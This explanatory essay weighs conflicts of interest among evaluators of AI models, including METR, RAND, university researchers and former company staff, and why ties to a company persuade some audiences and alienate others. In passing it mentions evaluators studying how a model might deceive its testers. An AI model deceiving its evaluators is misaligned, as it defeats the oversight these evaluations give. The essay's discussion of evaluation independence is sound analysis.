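Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese companies review each other's models. They would have the skill, but a company can gain customers by exaggerating a rival's faults, and two companies that expect to review each other repeatedly could both benefit from being lenient. A former Trump adviser proposed the programmer John Carmack instead. Carmack isn't known as an AI-risk advocate, but he founded his own AI company, and one person can't examine several large companies' models.

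University researchers would probably start with the most goodwill, to judge by the Future of Life Institute's survey. They could take over much of the testing of released models, but they would need the same access as METR to examine unreleased ones, and the companies would still control that access.

RAND has advised the American military since the 1940s, but it too has come under suspicion. Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* (2025) quoted a former defence official who accused RAND's head, Jason Matheny, of placing people with a "doomer" view of AI in government and at government contractors. RAND replied that it doesn't approach AI mainly as an existential threat.

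### Does a small field make overlap unavoidable?

AI companies and safety officials defend the ties by saying that AI research has always been a small, close-knit field. This defence has some merit. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, told NPR that only a few dozen organisations in the world do this work. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, said that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths.

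But this only makes some overlap likely. If 30 of 100 qualified evaluators have a serious tie to a particular company, a team of six chosen at random has only about a 12% chance of including none of them (roughly 0.7⁶). Someone who deliberately avoided the 30 would still have 70 people to choose from. The defence is stronger for rare skills, since there may be only two or three people who can interpret a certain kind of training record, and all of them may have worked for the company.

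It also works better for former employment, which brings expertise, than for a marriage or a shared office. Much of the work doesn't require a background in AI safety. Statisticians can check a trend line, and experienced programmers can time tasks or judge whether code is good enough to use.

### Why the same tie helps with one audience and hurts with another

Suppose an evaluator who once worked at an AI company would notice a hidden problem 80% of the time, and an outsider 40% of the time. A safety researcher thinks either would report 95% of the problems they noticed. By that estimate, the former employee has a 76% chance of noticing and reporting the problem, and the outsider has a 38% chance. A suspicious official accepts the same rates of noticing problems but thinks the former employee would report only 40% of those they noticed. This lowers the official's estimate for the former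 employee to 32%, below the outsider's 38%, so the official would choose the outsider.

Both are reasoning sensibly from what they believe. Reading about the evaluator's qualifications is unlikely to change the official's mind, because the official never doubted the evaluator's skill. A record of reporting things that embarrassed a former employer would be more relevant.

Ties to effective altruism divide people similarly, but here the sceptics usually suspect evaluators of raising false alarms. Anthropic sees years spent thinking about how a model might deceive its testers as training, while The Blaze sees them as indoctrination. A record of harsh reports would deepen that suspicion. The sceptics would be more impressed by METR's reassuring results, such as the trial in which AI slowed programmers down, so no single finding can win over both groups.

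An accurate measurement can therefore fail to persuade the people who most need it. If METR correctly finds that AI is speeding up AI research, an official who considers such warnings a commercial tactic may see the finding as another example. Greater precision won't help, because the official distrusts METR. A narrower study by a team the official trusts might help, even if its methods were no better. METR could let Booz Allen or a university group repeat one of its tests on a released model and publish the result without METR's approval. If the results matched, officials would have a reason to believe METR's finding even if they distrusted METR.
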